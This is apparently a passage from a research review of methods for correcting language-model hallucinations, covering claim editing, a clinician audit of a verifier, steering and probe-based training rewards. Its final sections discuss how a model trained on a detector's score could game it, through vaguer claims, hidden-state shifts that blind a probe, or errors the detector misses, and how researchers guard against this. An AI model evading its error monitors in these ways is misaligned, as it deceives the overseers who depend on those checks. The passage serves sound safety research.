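Editing changes only the claims that seem wrong, so it can keep the rest of a flagged answer. Two early methods, Chain-of-Verification and RARR, follow the same four steps, which *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) sets out:

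1. The model writes an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the answer's claims.
3. It answers those questions from memory or from retrieved evidence.
4. It rewrites the original answer to fit what it found.

For the Curie answer, a verification question might be "When did Marie Curie receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" If the reply is 1911, the model replaces 1908 in the draft. Chain-of-Verification answers each question separately from the draft, so the draft's wording has less influence on the replies. RARR retrieves outside evidence and makes small edits meant to keep the writer's intended meaning. The survey of training-free methods reports that RARR preserved this meaning in 90.0% of cases. FAVA (2024) instead trained a model to mark different types of error and write the corrections.

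Having a model check its answers from memory may reduce errors very little. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested Chain-of-Verification without tools on four models. On questions about formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, the error rate was 29.5% with the method and 31.3% without it. The paper does not treat this difference as an improvement. A fixed program graded the answers, so the models did not judge their own corrections.

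A likely reason is that the model that wrote the error also checks it, which can reproduce the original bias, according to *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026). Retrieving outside evidence helps but has drawbacks. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-step retrieval systems, checking a draft before release roughly doubles the waiting time, and the system may attach an irrelevant source to a claim just to satisfy a formatting rule.

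### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of editing the 916 RAGTruth responses that their detector had flagged. They split the responses into 7,926 claims and used a Qwen-2.5-32B model to estimate the probability that the source supported each one. They then tried to repair the 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5.

One of these claims was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the correct part. Replacement inserted "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison" from the source, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the system could delete the claim instead.

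Three language models then judged whether each edited response still contained unsupported content. Some of the rates below are derived from the differences the paper reports.

| | Unedited | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, judged by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinated, judged by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucinated, judged by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
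| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, with deletion removing the most hallucinations and also the most content. Deletion reduced the measured hallucination rate by 39 points with Qwen-2.5-32B as the judge, 26 with Llama and only four with Gemma. Qwen had also chosen which claims to repair, so its judgments may favour the edited responses. Gemma flagged nearly everything, while the human annotators had found hallucinations in only 81% of the unedited responses.

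The repairs also damaged good material. The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims to the human annotations. Among these, only 40% of the claims sent to repair contained anything the annotators had marked as unsupported. The system edited 83.5% of the responses the annotators considered clean.

Counting how many claims or how much text an edit keeps doesn't show whether the response is still useful. In one case, the system replaced an unsupported description of a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its scattered menu, and this counted as retained content despite the change of topic. Nobody measured whether the edited responses were complete, helpful or fluent.

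### What a human audit of corrections found

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) provides the best evidence here of how a correction system changes its answers, because people checked the system's verdicts. The researchers wrote 160 questions about four European heart guidelines, and GPT-5.4 answered them from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each factual claim with passages from the guidelines, and the system rewrote only the rejected claims. The researchers ran every question three times under four retrieval settings.

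They audited all 606 claims rejected on the first check. A practising internist confirmed every label of true hallucination.

| What the audit found | Rejected claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| A mistake by the verifier | 235 | 39% |
| A difference between sources | 50 | 8% |
| A difference between guideline versions | 37 | 6% |

Someone who trusted the verifier would therefore have reported about twice as many hallucinations as it correctly identified. A single run also caught only 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, depending on the retrieval setting, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Combining runs is an easy way to raise recall, but it also adds their false alarms together.

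The system checked and rewrote each answer repeatedly, and in 85% to 95% of cases it reached a version with no rejected claims. Those versions were not necessarily correct. The corrections themselves had introduced 35% of the genuine errors that the audit found in final answers. The verifier still rejected 76 claims in the final answers, 27 of which had been correct all along.

Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors fell to 1.7% in the final answers, a roughly tenfold reduction overall. But the internist also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and this review led to an estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). So the 1.7% probably leaves out some errors that the verifier never flagged. There is still good evidence that the system removed many errors, because people, not the verifier, decided which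 ones were real. A stronger verifier than GPT-4.1-mini might make fewer mistakes.

### Changing the generator's hidden states

The actions so far lower the delivered rate. One attempt to change what the generator writes is steering, which adds a vector to a hidden state as the model works:

h′ = h + αv

Here v points from the average hidden state for correct answers to the average for hallucinated ones, or the reverse, and α sets the size of the change. If v controls hallucination, moving the hidden state away from the hallucinated average should produce more correct answers.

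In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave the models 500 TriviaQA questions and changed one hidden state, in one layer, before each answer began, using six values of α in both directions. No wrong answer became correct, judged by an exact match with the reference.

A result of exactly zero is a little surprising, because even a random disturbance might correct an occasional answer. The change may have been too weak to have an effect, or so strong that it ruined the output. Roy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the direction has no causal role or their settings were wrong. The experiment does show that a working detector doesn't automatically provide a way to correct the hallucinations it finds.

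In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), adding or removing a learned direction changed how often a generator hallucinated. The study defined hallucinations as text that a supplied source doesn't support, so a model could improve by staying closer to the source. But adding or removing a direction can't supply a fact the model never learned, which it would need to answer a trivia question correctly.

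### Using probes as training rewards

Training can change how often a model hallucinates more permanently. In reinforcement learning, a model produces text, receives a reward for it, and becomes more likely to produce text that earns high rewards. A probe can supply the reward at much lower cost than a judge that searches the web for every claim.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, this way. One probe finds the checkable claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each one is hallucinated. If the estimated risk is high, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retraction or correction, and the reward combines that score with checks for readability and relevance.

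The researchers report 58% fewer hallucinations in long answers. This was for the full system, which generates 32 possible interventions for each flagged claim and uses the probes to pick one. If the original model made 100 hallucinated claims, the reduction would break down as follows:

- The trained model makes 10 fewer without any help from the detector.
- Inserting retractions and corrections as the model writes prevents another 35, because the model is more careful in the rest of the answer.
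- The retractions and corrections resolve a further 13.

Only the 10% reduction would remain if the operator switched the detector off. If the same reduction held for the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, the generation rate would fall from 20% to 18%. The untrained model with the detector and inserted interventions achieved a total reduction of about 31%, so much of the benefit requires no training.

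The answers lost little content by the measures available. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve merely by making fewer claims. With inserted interventions, the number fell to 59.1. But a retraction only marks a claim as doubtful and doesn't supply the right fact. Of the hallucinations the system caught (56% of the total), it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly.

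Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, measured the final rate. It had also produced the probes' training labels, so the evaluation isn't fully independent. As with SAPLMA in OpenHalDet, the probes may have learned the labeller's mistakes and received credit for them. Prasad and colleagues checked some labels by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The researchers estimate that using Gemini to provide rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

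### Could a model learn to satisfy the detector?

Training a model on a detector's score rewards answers that the detector rates as accurate, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model writes 200 hallucinations in 1,000 answers and the detector flags 140 of them. After training, the detector flags only 70 real hallucinations in 1,000 answers. The model may now write 100 hallucinations, of which the detector still catches 70%. Or it may still write 200, but in a form that cuts the detector's recall to 35%. The number of real hallucinations flagged is the same in both cases, so someone has to check the unflagged answers too to tell them apart.

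A model could pass a detector's checks without becoming more accurate. It might make vaguer claims, change its hidden states so that a probe no longer detects its errors, or make more of the kinds of error that the detector already misses.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Changes in the trained model's hidden states then can't raise the reward unless they also change the text. But the model could still learn to write false text that the probes score highly.

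Their results show no obvious sign of evasion. The number of claims barely changed, and in 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. The reward probes also chose successful interventions about equally often whether they were run on the original model or the trained one. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors was easier for the model than evading the probes. But they trained it for only 360 steps and acknowledge that further training might change this. Their checks also couldn't detect false claims that Gemini accepts as true.

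Even training a detector can change the generator if the two share weights. Obeso and colleagues found that some versions of their probe with add-on weights made the model more likely to admit uncertainty, although nothing rewarded this. They limited such changes by adding a penalty for shifting token probabilities away from the original model's. With a moderate penalty, the detector for Llama-3.1-8B still had an AUROC of 0.89, and a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 52.8% of the time.

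A drop in a probe's accuracy after training doesn't prove that the model has learned to hide its errors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives another explanation, based on probes meant to detect deception. If all of the probe's training examples come from tasks that require truthful answers, the true answer is always the expected one, so the probe could learn to recognise either. On a task that requires a false yes-or-no answer, a probe that had learned the expected answer would score below 0.5 as a truth detector, even if the model's hidden states still contained the truth.
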